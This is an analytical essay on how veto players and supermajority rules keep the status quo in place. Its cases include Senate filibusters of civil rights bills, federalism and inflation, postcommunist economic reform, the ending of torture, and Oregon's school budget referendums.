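Federal policy on segregation can be placed on a scale from 0, where each state may segregate and disfranchise its Black citizens, to 100, where federal officials enforce equal rights everywhere. In the first half of the twentieth century, policy was close to 0. This status quo was endogenous because Southern legislatures had written the segregation and voting laws, and they could keep them without anyone's consent in Washington.

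The senators who did most to preserve segregation also supported it. Facing South's *Confronting the anti-civil rights filibuster* (2021) quotes Russell telling the Senate in 1935 that he would make any sacrifice "to preserve and insure white supremacy". Drucker's *The Man in the Middle* (2012) describes him as disliking open controversy, preferring to settle disputes quietly, and believing that segregation was essential to the South. Robert Loevy's *To End All Segregation* adds that Russell disapproved of lynching. He still filibustered the anti-lynching bills to defend a principle about the limits of federal power.

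The Southerners could not hold the veto alone. In a Senate of 96 with everyone voting, cloture needed 64 votes, so 33 could prevent it. Tokarz (2019), in *Keeping America a White Man's Country*, counts eighteen senators in the core of the Southern bloc, which left them fifteen short. Russell therefore persuaded his colleagues to drop most of their openly racist language and talk about the Constitution, the traditions of the Senate and the danger of federal power, which appealed to conservatives from the North and West. In the closest vote of 1950, the 33 opponents of cloture included six Republicans. In May 1962, on a bill about literacy tests for voters, the 53 opponents were 23 Southern Democrats, 23 Republicans and seven Northern Democrats. The pivotal senator was therefore someone from outside the South who did not necessarily favour segregation but would not vote to end the debate.

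The status quo also shaped the electorate that chose the Southern senators. Koger points out that once Southern states had tilted the voting rules toward white citizens, few politicians there owed their careers to Black voters. In Mississippi in 1960, according to official figures, 422,256 of the roughly 1.17 million people of voting age were not white. Only 25,921 of these nonwhite residents, about 6 percent, had registered. More than a third of the state's adults therefore had almost no say in choosing two of the senators who were blocking voting rights bills.

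### The case that the filibuster forces compromise

Wawro and the political scientist Eric Schickler provide the best statistical evidence for the view of Senator Romney and other defenders of the filibuster. They find that after 1917 the sponsors of important bills more often assembled coalitions of two-thirds or more. A sponsor with those votes could persuade opponents that a filibuster was pointless, so cloture votes were rare partly because sponsors no longer needed them. Wawro concludes that filibusters altered many laws but did not make the Senate dysfunctional.

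Wawro also names civil rights as the main exception. Everyone expected a filibuster on civil rights, whereas on other subjects opponents did not always filibuster, and majorities smaller than two-thirds could often outlast those who did. The evidence also concerns the size of the winning coalition, and a large coalition may agree on a policy anywhere on the policy spectrum.

The Civil Rights Act of 1957, the first civil rights law since 1875, is less of a success for the defenders than it first appears, because Southern senators set out to weaken it before letting it pass. Part of President Eisenhower's bill, Part III, would have let the Attorney General sue to protect any civil right, including the right to attend an unsegregated school. The House passed the bill 286 to 126. Russell's bloc chose to weaken the bill rather than block it because it judged that a full filibuster would fail and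 might lead to a stronger bill or a stricter cloture rule.

Senators removed Part III by 52 to 38. They then voted 51 to 42 for jury trials in criminal contempt cases, so that local officials who defied federal court orders on voting would face juries from their own Southern communities. The Senate passed the amended bill by 72 to 18. In the final text, a judge could decide a voting case without a jury only if the penalty was no more than $300 or 45 days in jail. Senator Strom Thurmond of South Carolina spoke against it for a record 24 hours and 18 minutes, with no help from his Southern colleagues.

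Southern leaders made concessions in 1957 because they feared that refusing would leave them worse off, the same condition that made Calhoun's theory work in the tariff crisis of 1832–33. But they conceded very little. By January 1961 the Justice Department had filed nine voting suits under the 1957 act and its 1960 successor, and in Alabama fewer than 14 percent of non-white adults were registered to vote. On the line from 0 to 100, the status quo had moved from near 0 to perhaps 5.

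The filibuster was only partly responsible for that small movement. The votes that removed Part III and added the juries needed only simple majorities, and 18 Republicans joined 34 Democrats against Part III. Some of them worried that the section was too broad. Others, according to the *Chronology*, voted to remove it because it had become the chief obstacle to passing any bill, and the threat of a filibuster probably swayed those senators.

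The act of 1960 followed the same pattern. The House passed it 311 to 109, but a March attempt to end a round-the-clock filibuster in the Senate failed 42 to 53, according to the Senate's record. The leaders of both parties opposed cloture, saying senators should first agree on the bill's contents. The Senate eventually passed a law, 71 to 18, that let judges appoint referees to register Black voters, but only after the Justice Department won a lawsuit and a court found a "pattern or practice" of discrimination in the area. Each applicant then had to try again to register, be refused, and prove to the court that he or she met the state's requirements. State officials could still challenge the referee's findings. Many Southern members said they could "live with" the result.

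The 1964 law was very different. In 1963 civil rights demonstrations took place in about 800 cities and towns, and 200,000 people marched in Washington. President Kennedy proposed a broad bill covering hotels, restaurants, schools and federal spending. In October the administration negotiated a new version with House Republicans, who insisted on some softer provisions, such as special courts in place of federal voting registrars. The new version also added a commission on equal employment, which Kennedy's bill had left out. The House passed the bill in February 1964 by 290 to 130.

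Russell's bloc filibustered for 60 working days. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, thought the sections on public accommodations and employment went too far, and negotiated changes that gave local agencies more time to settle complaints before the Justice Department sued. On June 10 the Senate voted for cloture by 71 to 29, with 27 Republicans in favour, according to the U.S. Senate's list and Jacobson's account. It was the first time senators had ended a filibuster of a civil rights bill. The Voting Rights Act followed in 1965 and a fair housing law in 1968.

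The Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the best historical case for the filibuster as a source of compromise. Supporters needed 67 votes to end debate, so they had to win over Everett Dirksen, the Senate Republican leader, and the law passed with strong support from both parties. A law passed by a bare majority might have caused more resentment. The filibuster now also protects the law, since senators who wanted to repeal it would need 60 votes to end debate.

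The 1964 case has two weaknesses as evidence, however. Negotiations with House Republicans in 1963 produced a similar compromise even though the House has no filibuster, because the administration needed Republican votes there too. And the outcome did not lie between the demands of segregationists and those of the civil rights movement. Dirksen won changes in enforcement, but Russell's bloc suffered what Tokarz calls "total defeat". Policy stayed near 0 for decades and then moved most of the way across the line within about four years. A rule that moderated policy should have produced smaller steps, starting earlier.

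The defence is weaker still for today's filibuster, which demands less of senators than Russell's did. Under the current rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains, sixteen senators file a motion to end debate, and the Senate normally votes two days of session later. Opponents seldom have to hold the floor in the meantime. Koger notes that for most of the Senate's history filibustering took effort and political capital, so senators reserved it for what they cared about most. An opponent who can block a bill with almost no effort or loss of political capital has little reason to bargain over it.

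Some Republicans have taken 1964 as their model and proposed a return to the talking filibuster to pass the SAVE Act, which would require proof of citizenship to register to vote. The congressional scholar Matt Glassman thinks this is naive. He suspects that many of them hope to pass the bill unchanged by wearing out the other side rather than compromising.

### How much of the delay the filibuster explains

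Cloture votes give a rough test of whether the filibuster blocked a bill. If a majority voted to end debate and lost, the supermajority rule stopped the bill at that point. If supporters lacked a majority, the bill would probably have had difficulty passing under any rule. The table lists the cloture votes on civil rights bills from 1938 to 1964 and the number of votes needed for cloture.

| Vote | Bill | For | Against | Needed | Majority for cloture? |
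|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 1938 | Lynching | 37 | 51 | 59 | No |
| Feb 1938 | Lynching | 42 | 46 | 59 | No |
| Nov 1942 | Poll tax | 37 | 41 | 52 | No |
| May 1944 | Poll tax | 36 | 44 | 54 | No |
| Feb 1946 | Fair employment | 48 | 36 | 56 | Yes |
| Jul 1946 | Poll tax | 39 | 33 | 48 | Yes |
| May 1950 | Fair employment | 52 | 32 | 64 | Yes |
| Jul 1950 | Fair employment | 55 | 33 | 64 | Yes |
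| Mar 1960 | Voting rights | 42 | 53 | 64 | No |
| May 9, 1962 | Literacy tests | 43 | 53 | 64 | No |
| May 14, 1962 | Literacy tests | 42 | 52 | 63 | No |
| Jun 1964 | Civil rights | 71 | 29 | 67 | Passed |

Supporters had a majority in four of the eleven failures. The poll tax vote of July 1946 is the clearest case of the filibuster alone defeating a bill. The House had already passed the bill by 251 to 105, and the following year Truman's committee on civil rights recommended abolishing the tax. Without the two-thirds rule, Congress would probably have ended poll taxes in federal elections then. Instead, they ended through a constitutional amendment that the states ratified in 1964, when only five states still charged the tax. Even so, a ban in 1946 would have left registrars with literacy tests and other ways to turn Black voters away.

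The fair employment bills are harder to judge. Under majority rule, the Senate would have passed a bill creating a commission with enforcement powers in 1946 or 1950. But in 1946 the House bill was stuck in committee, and in 1950 the House had voted 222 to 178 to remove the enforcement powers, with 104 Republicans joining the Southern Democrats. The two chambers would have had to bargain, perhaps over a commission with some enforcement powers.

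The numbers also understate the effect of the filibuster, because leaders avoided fights they expected to lose. In 1949 the Senate majority leader announced that the administration would not seek a vote on any civil rights bill that session. Committees also approved several fair employment bills that never reached the floor. Binder and Steven Smith identify 16 bills of all kinds that filibusters defeated between 1917 and 1975 despite apparent support from both chambers and the President. They argue that meaningful civil rights laws would have come earlier without the supermajority rule. Wawro finds this convincing, but says nobody can be sure that civil rights bills had committed majorities before the 1960s.

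Senate and House committees were a second obstacle. Southern Democrats rarely lost elections, so they rose by seniority to chair important committees. The Senate Judiciary Committee had refused to send 121 consecutive civil rights bills to the floor before 1964, according to Loevy's *To End All Segregation*. In the House, the Rules Committee held up fair employment bills for years. But a determined majority could get around a committee. In 1957 senators voted 45 to 39 to bypass Judiciary and put the House civil rights bill on the calendar. In 1960 the Rules Committee released a civil rights bill when a petition to force it out was eight signatures short. Committees therefore delayed civil rights bills mostly when supporters could not, or would not, gather a majority to bypass them.

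How much Northern politicians cared about civil rights is also in question, because Congress often voted civil rights measures down by simple majority, without a filibuster. In 1948 the Senate set aside a ban on segregation in the armed forces by 67 to 7, and a proposal to make lynching a soldier a federal crime by 61 to 7. In 1949 both chambers rejected bans on segregation in public housing. Some of those who voted no were protecting the larger bill. In 1955, for example, the House dropped a military reserve bill after an attached amendment against segregated National Guard units endangered the whole measure. But margins as large as those in 1948 are hard to explain by tactics alone.

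Koger argues that because any senator can filibuster, supporters of civil rights could have held up bills that the South wanted until they got a vote on their own. They almost never did. The one exception he gives came in August 1937, when they threatened to filibuster the resolution to end the session. Barkley, who wanted to go home, promised them a debate on the anti-lynching bill, and that promise led to the six-week filibuster of 1938. Koger thinks that one reason they rarely used this tactic was that Northern senators had few Black constituents in those years. The Portside essay gives a less damning reason, which is that Northern liberals lacked the numbers and discipline for such contests. Either way, Southern senators cared more about keeping segregation than Northern senators cared about ending it, and a rule that rewards persistence helped them.

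Koger also rejects the conclusion, which he attributes to Adam Jentleson's book *Kill Switch*, that the filibuster is itself a racist institution. Binder's count in Good Authority partly supports him, since at least 10 of the 40 known filibusters between 1837 and 1917 concerned race and the rest concerned other things. In the 1920s and 1930s, progressives filibustered what they saw as handouts to big business.

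The evidence supports a middling estimate of the filibuster's effect. The filibuster very likely delayed the end of the poll tax by more than a decade and may have delayed a federal law against job discrimination by nearly as long. It also weakened the acts of 1957 and 1960. It made it easy for lukewarm supporters to let anti-lynching bills fail, and a majority might have passed one if forced to vote. The protests of 1963 and the shift in Northern opinion better explain why cloture failed by 43 to 53 in 1962 and succeeded by 71 to 29 two years later, since the rule had not changed.

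Policy changed faster where the Senate had no veto. After the defeat of 1922, the NAACP put much of its effort into lawsuits, and in 1954 the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools. In July 1948, weeks after the Senate had voted down a ban on segregation in the armed forces, Truman ordered an end to it. Unilateral action also had limits. As a candidate in 1960, Kennedy said that a president could end discrimination in federally assisted housing "by a stroke of his pen". The order didn't need the Senate's approval, but he waited until November 1962 to sign it because he feared losing Southern votes on his other bills.

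## Inflation and torture across countries

Segregation is only one case, and a defender of vetoes could respond with a country where a veto saved a good law. A fairer test compares many countries whose policies started in different places. If vetoes make policy moderate, countries with many veto players should move toward the middle wherever they started. If vetoes only make policy stable, both good and bad policies should last longer in those countries. Political scientists have studied both possibilities with data on inflation and torture.

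### Inflation in federations

Inflation suits the test because almost nobody wants a high rate, which makes bad starting points fairly easy to identify, and because statistical offices record the rate every year. Governments affect inflation mainly through the money supply. If a government spends more than it collects and the central bank creates money to cover the difference, prices rise.

Treisman (2000), in *Decentralization and Inflation*, used average annual inflation rates from 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s to ask whether decentralization, the division of power between a national government and its regions, makes inflation easier or harder to control. Regions that can block the national government might make its promise of stable prices more believable. But regions might also overspend and leave the rest of the country to pay, which would push inflation up. Treisman also considered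 a third possibility, which follows from veto player theory. A federal structure adds veto players, so it might preserve whatever monetary policy a country already has.

He found no clear relationship between decentralization and the level of inflation. Political decentralization did appear to reduce change in relative inflation, meaning a country's rate compared with other countries' rates. Relative rates are the right measure for these decades because the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979 pushed up prices almost everywhere. Among countries that started with low inflation, mostly developed ones, inflation tended to rise more slowly in federations than in unitary states, where the national government has final authority over the regions. Among countries that started with high inflation, mostly developing ones, it tended to rise faster in federations.

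If federalism helps keep inflation low in some countries and high in others, the two effects can cancel out, and a researcher who compared only averages would conclude that federalism makes no difference. In 1989 West Germany, Switzerland, Argentina and Brazil were all federations, but prices rose by about 3 percent in the first two and by more than 1,000 percent in the other two.

Inflation climbed in the federations that started with high inflation, although one might expect it to stay where it was if vetoes freeze policy. Frozen policy can produce a worsening outcome because the economy reacts to it. For example, a government might cover the same share of its spending every year by creating money. As people come to expect rising prices, they spend their money sooner, which pushes prices up further. Taxes that citizens pay months after the government assesses them are worth less when they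 arrive, so the deficit grows and the government creates more money, all without any change in the law. Treisman's other findings fit this reading. Political decentralization seemed to lock in how independent a country's central bank was in practice, whether that was a lot or a little, and whether regional governments had to live within their budgets or could count on a national bailout.

A second puzzle is why high inflation lasts when every player seems to think it too high. On the line from 0 to 100 in the first section, a status quo like that can come down. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) gives the standard explanation. Everyone may want lower inflation, but ending it means raising somebody's taxes or cutting somebody's income, and each group would rather another group paid. Suppose the total cost is 10, and the group that gives in first will pay 8 while the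 other pays 2. If each month of high inflation costs each group 1, a group that expects its rival to give in within five months does better to wait, because it loses at most 5 to save 6. If both groups expect this, inflation continues. If they had to split the cost equally, neither would gain by waiting, and they would settle at once.

Veto players can therefore agree that the status quo is terrible and still leave it in place if each specific reform would hurt at least one of them. This makes Treisman's pattern plausible, although it doesn't prove that vetoes caused it.

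Countries do not become federations at random. Federations tend to be large, and large economies usually trade less relative to their size, which could make their inflation follow its own course whatever their constitutions allow. Most of the countries that started with low inflation were rich and most that started with high inflation were poor, so the two halves of the result come from very different sets of countries. Argentina and Brazil, the two most extreme examples of federal inflation, were also federations largely on paper for much of the period, because the military regimes that ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983 and Brazil until 1985 did not let governors act as independent veto players.

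Despite these doubts, the pattern is hard to explain with a single rival cause. Treisman found that the effect reversed with the starting point, as veto player theory predicts. If federations were just badly run, their inflation should have risen faster from low starting points too, and if they were just prudent, it should have risen more slowly from high ones.

### Locking in a good policy

His result suggests that vetoes are good for countries that began with low inflation. Philip Keefer and David Stasavage (2003) explain why in *The Limits of Delegation*, a study of veto players and central banks.

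Governments are as tempted to break promises of low inflation as promises of low taxes on new factories. Once workers and firms have signed contracts expecting steady prices, looser monetary policy can reduce unemployment for a while. People learn to expect this and ask for higher wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The usual remedy is to hand monetary policy to an independent central bank. But parliament can repeal the law that made the bank independent, or the government can dismiss the bank's governor. Where one party controls every branch of government, it may end the bank's independence once it becomes inconvenient.

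Suppose the central bank sets policy to produce 2 percent inflation. A governing party that wants 6 percent and rules alone can override the bank and get 6. If it needs the consent of a coalition partner that wants 3 percent, the two cannot agree on anything above 4, because the partner would rather stay at 2. If the partner wants 2 percent, the bank's policy stands. Keefer and Stasavage found that delegating monetary policy was more likely to make a government's promises credible in countries with several veto players, and that politicians there were less likely to replace the governor of the central bank. The effect was larger where the veto players' aims were further apart.

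Disagreement among politicians is useful here because it leaves the bank's decision in place, but someone first had to make that decision the default. If the bank habitually prints whatever the treasury asks for, and coalition partners can't agree on a reform, the same disagreement keeps the printing going. In Keefer and Stasavage's account, whether vetoes make promises credible depends on how certain people are about where the status quo lies, who sets the agenda, and whether the politicians have delegated the decision.

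A policy can be worth locking in even if it is not moderate. Economists have long recommended appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the average voter does, because the average voter's representatives would be tempted to allow more inflation than they had promised. If that works, inflation is lower than it would have been under politicians near the centre, and most people are better off.

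This is probably the strongest argument for veto players in the literature, and it also applies to property rights and to the civil liberties that Tsebelis had in mind. But the evidence for it has a gap. *Veto Players and the Choice of Monetary Institutions* argues that veto players also influence which monetary arrangements a country adopts. In unitary states where one party normally governs alone, voters can easily tell who is manipulating the economy, and parties prefer flexible exchange rates and a central bank that answers to the government. Countries with independent banks are therefore more likely to differ from the rest in other ways too. A study that finds independent banks work better alongside several veto players may partly be comparing countries that wanted low inflation with countries that cared less about it.

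Scholars of currency crises disagree about the harm done by the same rigidity. Some argue that dispersed power slows the reforms a country needs after a devaluation. Others reply that investors distrust a government with hardly any checks on it, since it can drop its reforms as easily as it adopted them. The usual assumption is that a country adjusts more easily when it has fewer veto players, but Tommasi and colleagues dispute this. After communism collapsed, researchers could test the assumption on about two dozen countries that all needed to change at once.

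### Reform after communism

Gehlbach and Malesky (2007), in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, accept that adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, the set of policies that can replace the status quo. They point out that the agenda setter chooses from this set. If the new veto player also gains the right to propose, policy may move further than before.

Their argument also places policies on a line, where 0 is a socialist economy and 100 is a fully reformed market economy. A president wants 40 and a parliament wants 70. The table shows where policy ends up from three starting points, depending on who has a veto and who proposes.

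| Status quo | President decides alone | President proposes, parliament can veto | Parliament proposes, president can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 | 40 | 50 | 70 |

If policy starts at 10, the president will accept anything up to 70, which is as far from the president's preferred 40 as 10 is. A parliament that controls the agenda can therefore propose 70 and get it, moving policy 60 points, whereas the president alone would have moved it 30. If policy starts at 60, nothing can change once both have a veto. So the parliament that brought about a large reform can also stop the president from undoing it. Gehlbach and Malesky find this surprising because it implies that a country need not choose between passing reforms and making them last.

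The result depends on what the new player wants. A parliament that wanted only 20 would propose 20, and the country would get less reform than under the president alone. The 70 in the table is exactly what one of the two players wanted, not a midpoint.

To test the idea, Gehlbach and Malesky used 282 country-years of data from 24 countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development rates these countries' reform progress each year in eight areas, from price controls to banking. They averaged the ratings and rescaled them from 0 to 100. For veto players they used an index by Witold Henisz that counts a legislature as a check only if a party other than the executive's controls it. They then estimated how veto players affected the size of the yearly change in the reform index, in either direction, and let that effect depend on how far reform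 had already gone.

In the simplest version, the estimated effect of moving one unit up the veto player index is 8.6 − 0.168 × (level of reform). The index ran only from 0 to 0.667 in the sample, so a typical difference between countries, about 0.225, is easier to interpret than a full unit. Near a reform level of 0, a country that much higher on the index changed by about 2 points more per year, which is large compared with the average yearly change of 3.8. At a level of 80, it changed by about 1 point less. The effect is zero at a level of 8.6 ÷ 0.168, or roughly 51. In the other versions, which allow for a country's wealth, its distance from Western Europe, war and similar influences, the turning point falls between about 43 and 48.

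The turning point also differs by area of reform. The estimated turning point is about 72 for trade liberalization and 83 for the sale of small shops and services, which provoked little opposition. It is about 40 for restructuring state enterprises and 44 for reforming banks, which threatened people with something to lose. This pattern fits the theory's prediction that players who agree on the direction of change for longer can keep reforming for longer. But three of the eight areas, including price liberalization and the sale of large enterprises, show no reliable reversal, and Gehlbach and Malesky warn that a score of 50 may not mean the same thing in different areas.

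The evidence also includes no direct measure of what the veto players in each country wanted or of who controlled the agenda, so consensus and agenda control are inferences from the pattern. Because the data show the size of changes but not their direction, the slowdown at high levels could mean that vetoes blocked attempts to reverse reform, which would clearly be good, or that they blocked further reform, which might not be. And a country that broke sharply with communism in 1989 may have gained both competing parties and public support for markets, in which case the parties would get credit for a reform that people wanted anyway.

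Gehlbach and Malesky (2010), in *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform*, developed a different explanation. Half-finished reform creates winners who want to keep it half-finished, such as a manager who could buy oil at a controlled domestic price and sell it abroad at the world price. With a formal model, they show that veto players can weaken special interests like these, which prefer an inefficient reform to a thorough one, and that reversals are also less likely when there are several veto players. Roughly, a lobby that has captured a president can get its way if the president decides alone, but will find it harder if others must agree. They again found support in the postcommunist countries. The political scientist Joel Hellman had similarly argued in 1998 that the main danger to these reforms came from their early winners and that governments which included the losers took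 reform further.

This is a serious correction to the idea that more veto players always mean less change, but it does not show that they make policy moderate. The countries that moved quickly were those whose status quo lay outside the range that the players wanted, where the simple model also allows large moves. Once policy came within that range, more veto players again meant less change. Gehlbach and Malesky cite work by Conor O'Dwyer and Branislav Kovalčík, who found that later and less popular reforms, such as flat taxes, were more likely in countries with few veto players.

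### Stopping torture

Few policies are further from what the people they affect would choose than torture, and no reasonable person wants a government to settle on a moderate amount of it. *What Stops the Torture?* (2010), by the political scientists Courtenay Conrad and Will Moore, examines how governments stop torturing, which they rarely do. A state whose agents tortured people in one year had a 93 percent chance of doing so in the next. At that rate, nearly half of all torturing states would continue for another ten years without a break.

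Their explanation starts with the relationship between a country's leader and the people who guard and question prisoners. Interrogators work out of sight, so a leader who wants them to stop torturing has to set up a way to monitor and punish them. Most leaders won't do this without a reason. Voters and journalists can give them one, but not while the state faces violent opposition, when governments almost never stop torture.

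Conrad and Moore found that after the violence ended, states with elections and a free press were considerably more likely to stop torturing. More veto points, meaning more places in the government where someone could block a decision, made stopping less likely. Even a modest difference in the yearly chance of stopping can lead to a larger gap after several years. For illustration, if states with few veto points had a 30 percent chance of stopping each year and states with many had a 15 percent chance, about 66 percent of the first group and 39 percent of the second would have stopped after three years.

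The direction of this finding is more reliable than any estimate of its size, because torture rarely ends. If torture has a 93 percent chance of continuing from one year to the next, a hundred country-years of torture include only about seven endings. Researchers must use those endings to separate the effect of vetoes from the effects of elections, the press and violent dissent, so a few unusual countries can shift the estimate.

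The sample is also a problem. Conrad and Moore studied how torture ends, so every country in their data was already torturing people. Vetoes might make a government less likely to start, but the sample leaves out democracies with strong checks that never tortured or that stopped before the data begin, so they can't count as evidence in favour of vetoes. The democracies with strong checks that remain may be unusually persistent torturers for reasons unrelated to their constitutions.

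Torture is also hard to observe. Researchers generally rely on the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, and those organisations learn more about countries where opposition parties, courts and newspapers can speak freely. A government with many checks might therefore seem to keep torturing for longer partly because more of its torture gets reported. The political scientist Christopher Fariss has argued that the monitors have also become stricter over time, looking in more places and counting more acts as abuse. If so, a country could treat its prisoners somewhat better and still get the same bad rating.

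Even so, there is good reason to expect vetoes to hinder efforts to end torture. Most governments that torture do so without legal authority, and often in violation of their own laws. Torture can therefore begin without a vote, when an interior minister ignores abuses or a police commander learns that nobody will ask how he got a confession. Ending it may take new inspectors, new rules of evidence, a budget and prosecutions, each of which someone can block. Vetoes can thus stop a reform without restraining the practice it is meant to correct, much as the Senate's rules applied to an anti-lynching bill but not to a sheriff who let the mob in.

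In July 2008, before the study appeared in print, Moore said that the United States would probably keep its interrogation methods for some time. The study had not looked at the country specifically, but power there was divided among many bodies, which he saw as a hurdle to change. One attempt at change had already failed that March, when President George W. Bush vetoed a bill that would have held the Central Intelligence Agency to the Army's interrogation manual. The House voted 225 to 188 to override him, far short of the two-thirds required.

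On January 22, 2009, two days after taking office, President Barack Obama imposed the same restriction by executive order. He needed nobody's consent, just as the Justice Department's lawyers had needed no vote in Congress when they approved the harsh methods in 2002. Between these two unilateral actions, the constitutional system protected a status quo that one branch had created by itself. Congress put Obama's restriction into law in 2015. The vetoes now protect that restriction, because a president who wanted to bring the old methods back lawfully would first have to get a new statute through both chambers.

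One country's experience can't confirm a statistical result, and this case is mixed evidence for Conrad and Moore, since the number of veto points did not stop Obama from changing interrogation policy. It does suggest that counting veto points in a constitution is a poor guide to who can block a particular change. The president could change interrogation policy alone, while a finance minister trying to lower inflation in a federation may need the provinces to cooperate. An index that gives each country a single score for all subjects hides such differences, which probably makes real effects harder to find in all of these studies.

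None of these researchers could choose how many veto players a country had, and the history that shaped a country's constitution may also explain its policy. Adjusting for wealth or war does not remove differences that nobody measured. The inflation results deserve more confidence than the torture results, because Treisman compared good starting points with bad ones and found that the effect of federalism changes direction between them, whereas Conrad and Moore could study only bad ones. A stronger test would keep the same voters and rules and change only the policy that takes effect if the voters fail to agree.

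## School budget votes in Oregon

Oregon came close to providing that test. For much of the twentieth century its school districts put their budgets to local voters, and state law fixed what a district could spend if the voters refused. This amount differed greatly between districts for reasons dating back to 1916, and in 1987 the state set a new minimum for all of them at once. Unlike in the earlier cases, the veto in Oregon did not freeze policy. Voters approved new budgets year after year, yet a budget could still end up well above what most of them wanted.

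### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, argued that many public budgets are set by a vote on a single proposal. A school superintendent or board writes the proposal, and voters can pass or reject it but can't amend it. If they reject it, the district falls back on a budget prescribed by law, which is the status quo in this case. Economists had often assumed that majority voting produces the budget the median voter prefers, because two candidates competing for office would both do best by promising it.

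They assumed that the agenda setter wants as much money as possible. They did not mean this as an accusation, since a superintendent may sincerely value extra school spending more than most taxpayers do.

Suppose spending runs from 0 to 100, the superintendent wants 90, and the deciding voter wants 50. The voter compares the proposed budget with the fallback q, prefers whichever is closer to 50, and votes yes if they are equally close. If q is below 50, the voter will accept any proposal from q to 100 − q, which is as far above 50 as q is below it. The superintendent proposes 100 − q or 90, whichever is lower.

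| Fallback budget | Budgets the voter would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 |
| 50 | 50 only | 50 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 90 |

The veto ensures that the voter never ends up worse off than under the fallback. But when the fallback is 10, this protects the voter very little, because a budget of 90 is no worse for the voter. The worse the fallback, the more extreme the proposal the voter will accept. For the same reason, the parliament in Gehlbach and Malesky's argument could move policy from 10 to 70.

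Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that most voters may be better off if the school board can raise some taxes without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". In the table, a board that can spend only 10 without a vote ends up with 90, while a board that can spend 40 without a vote ends up with 60, which is closer to what the voter wants.

Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to a reform that was fashionable in the 1970s. Some members of Congress wanted to review federal programs from a base of zero every five years, hoping to end the wasteful ones. Romer and Rosenthal suspected that this might strengthen the agencies. No majority would let the courts or national defense go unfunded, so a busy committee that had to choose between an agency's request and nothing might approve a larger request than before.

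### A fallback from 1916

In Oregon, a district could raise a certain amount of property tax each year without a vote. Romer and Rosenthal simplify the rule to

fallback = base × 1.06^(year − 1916),

where the base depends on what the district spent in 1916. A dollar of base in 1916 had grown to about $25 by 1971. But many districts had a very small base or none, so their fallback was close to zero whatever their schools cost to run. As late as 1989, 100 of the state's 303 districts had no base and had to ask voters for money every year, according to Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*.

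This helps researchers because neither the superintendent nor the voters of 1971 had chosen the fallback. A district that spent little in 1916 may differ from others in ways that still mattered 55 years later, so this isn't a perfect experiment, but it is much better than comparing national constitutions.

If voters rejected a budget, the district could try again, up to a legal limit that varied over the years but never exceeded eight votes. If every attempt failed, it had only the fallback. In Eagle Point, a town of 2,600 people, voters rejected five budgets of nearly $5 million between April and the autumn, and the schools closed on October 15, 1976, Time reported. Estacada closed its schools in November 1981 after voters rejected its budget for the fifth time in a year, by 1,784 votes to 1,635, according to Education Week (1981). Two years later Junction City shut a high school that the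 federal government had just named one of the best in the nation. Its voters had refused a levy that would have raised property taxes by 37.8 percent, Education Week (1983) reported. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* reported nine closures between 1976 and September 1987.

These closures happened because superintendents misjudged what voters would accept. A superintendent who knew the voters' limit exactly would always have asked for an amount that just passed. The closures were rare, but they made the threat believable in every other district with a low fallback.

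### How spending changed with the fallback

Two 1982 studies, one by Romer and Rosenthal alone and one with colleagues, found that the fallback helped to explain what Oregon districts spent. Equations that included it fitted the data significantly better than the usual ones, which assumed that the median voter got their preferred budget. In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) then examined both votes and spending in 111 districts that held budget elections in 1971, adjusting for income, the local tax price of a dollar of school spending, and the number of students per family.

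The estimated threshold is about $211 per student. Below it, voters seem to have treated the fallback as too little to keep schools open. Districts just below the threshold proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than districts just above it. That is roughly $100 per student on the average budget financed from local taxes, which was about $730. The difference is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

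Above the threshold, however, the result doesn't match the table of fallbacks and outcomes. A fallback 10 percent higher went with a proposal almost 2 percent higher, although the simple model predicts a lower one. At that rate, a district whose fallback was about twice the threshold would propose as much as one facing closure. Romer and Rosenthal could explain this, because their earlier paper, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), had shown that the direction of the effect is uncertain when the superintendent can't predict who will turn out to vote. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. The evidence supports an effect from the threat of closure more than it supports a smooth trade-off in which worse fallbacks lead to larger budgets.

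The effect is also much smaller than in the numerical example, where lowering the fallback from 40 to 10 raised the budget by half. Superintendents may have wanted smaller budgets than the theory assumes, or may have feared losing the vote. A budget can also exceed the median voter's preference without being immoderate in the sense used here. Pupils can't vote, and if taxpayers undervalue schools, a somewhat larger budget could be closer to the middle of what everyone affected wants.

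Voters also misjudged the fallback. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student whether or not the levy passed. Ladha and colleagues found that voters behaved almost as if this money did not exist, so an extra dollar of state aid led to an extra dollar of spending and no cut in local taxes. Had voters counted the aid, nearly all districts would have been above the threshold, and superintendents would have lost much of their bargaining power. A veto's value can therefore depend on what its holder believes will happen after a refusal, as well as on what would really happen.

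### Repeated votes and other objections

Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (1990) that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. It has one proposer, one issue and no amendments. If voters could amend the superintendent's proposed budget of 90, majority rule would bring it down to 50, as it brought policy to 55 in the first section's example. In real districts, voters could also elect a different school board. Romer and Rosenthal doubted that this would restrain spending much, because running for a school board takes time and money, and those who run tend to be the people who care most about schools.

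Oregon's repeated votes are a more serious objection to Romer and Rosenthal's model, in which voters take no account of the next vote. A voter who expects a second, smaller proposal has a reason to reject the first. After voters approved only 15 of 105 levies in May 1984, Jan Ryan, a state education official, told Education Week that residents tended to vote no the first time, which forced districts to trim their budgets before the next ballot (*Grades Are Skewed*, 1984).

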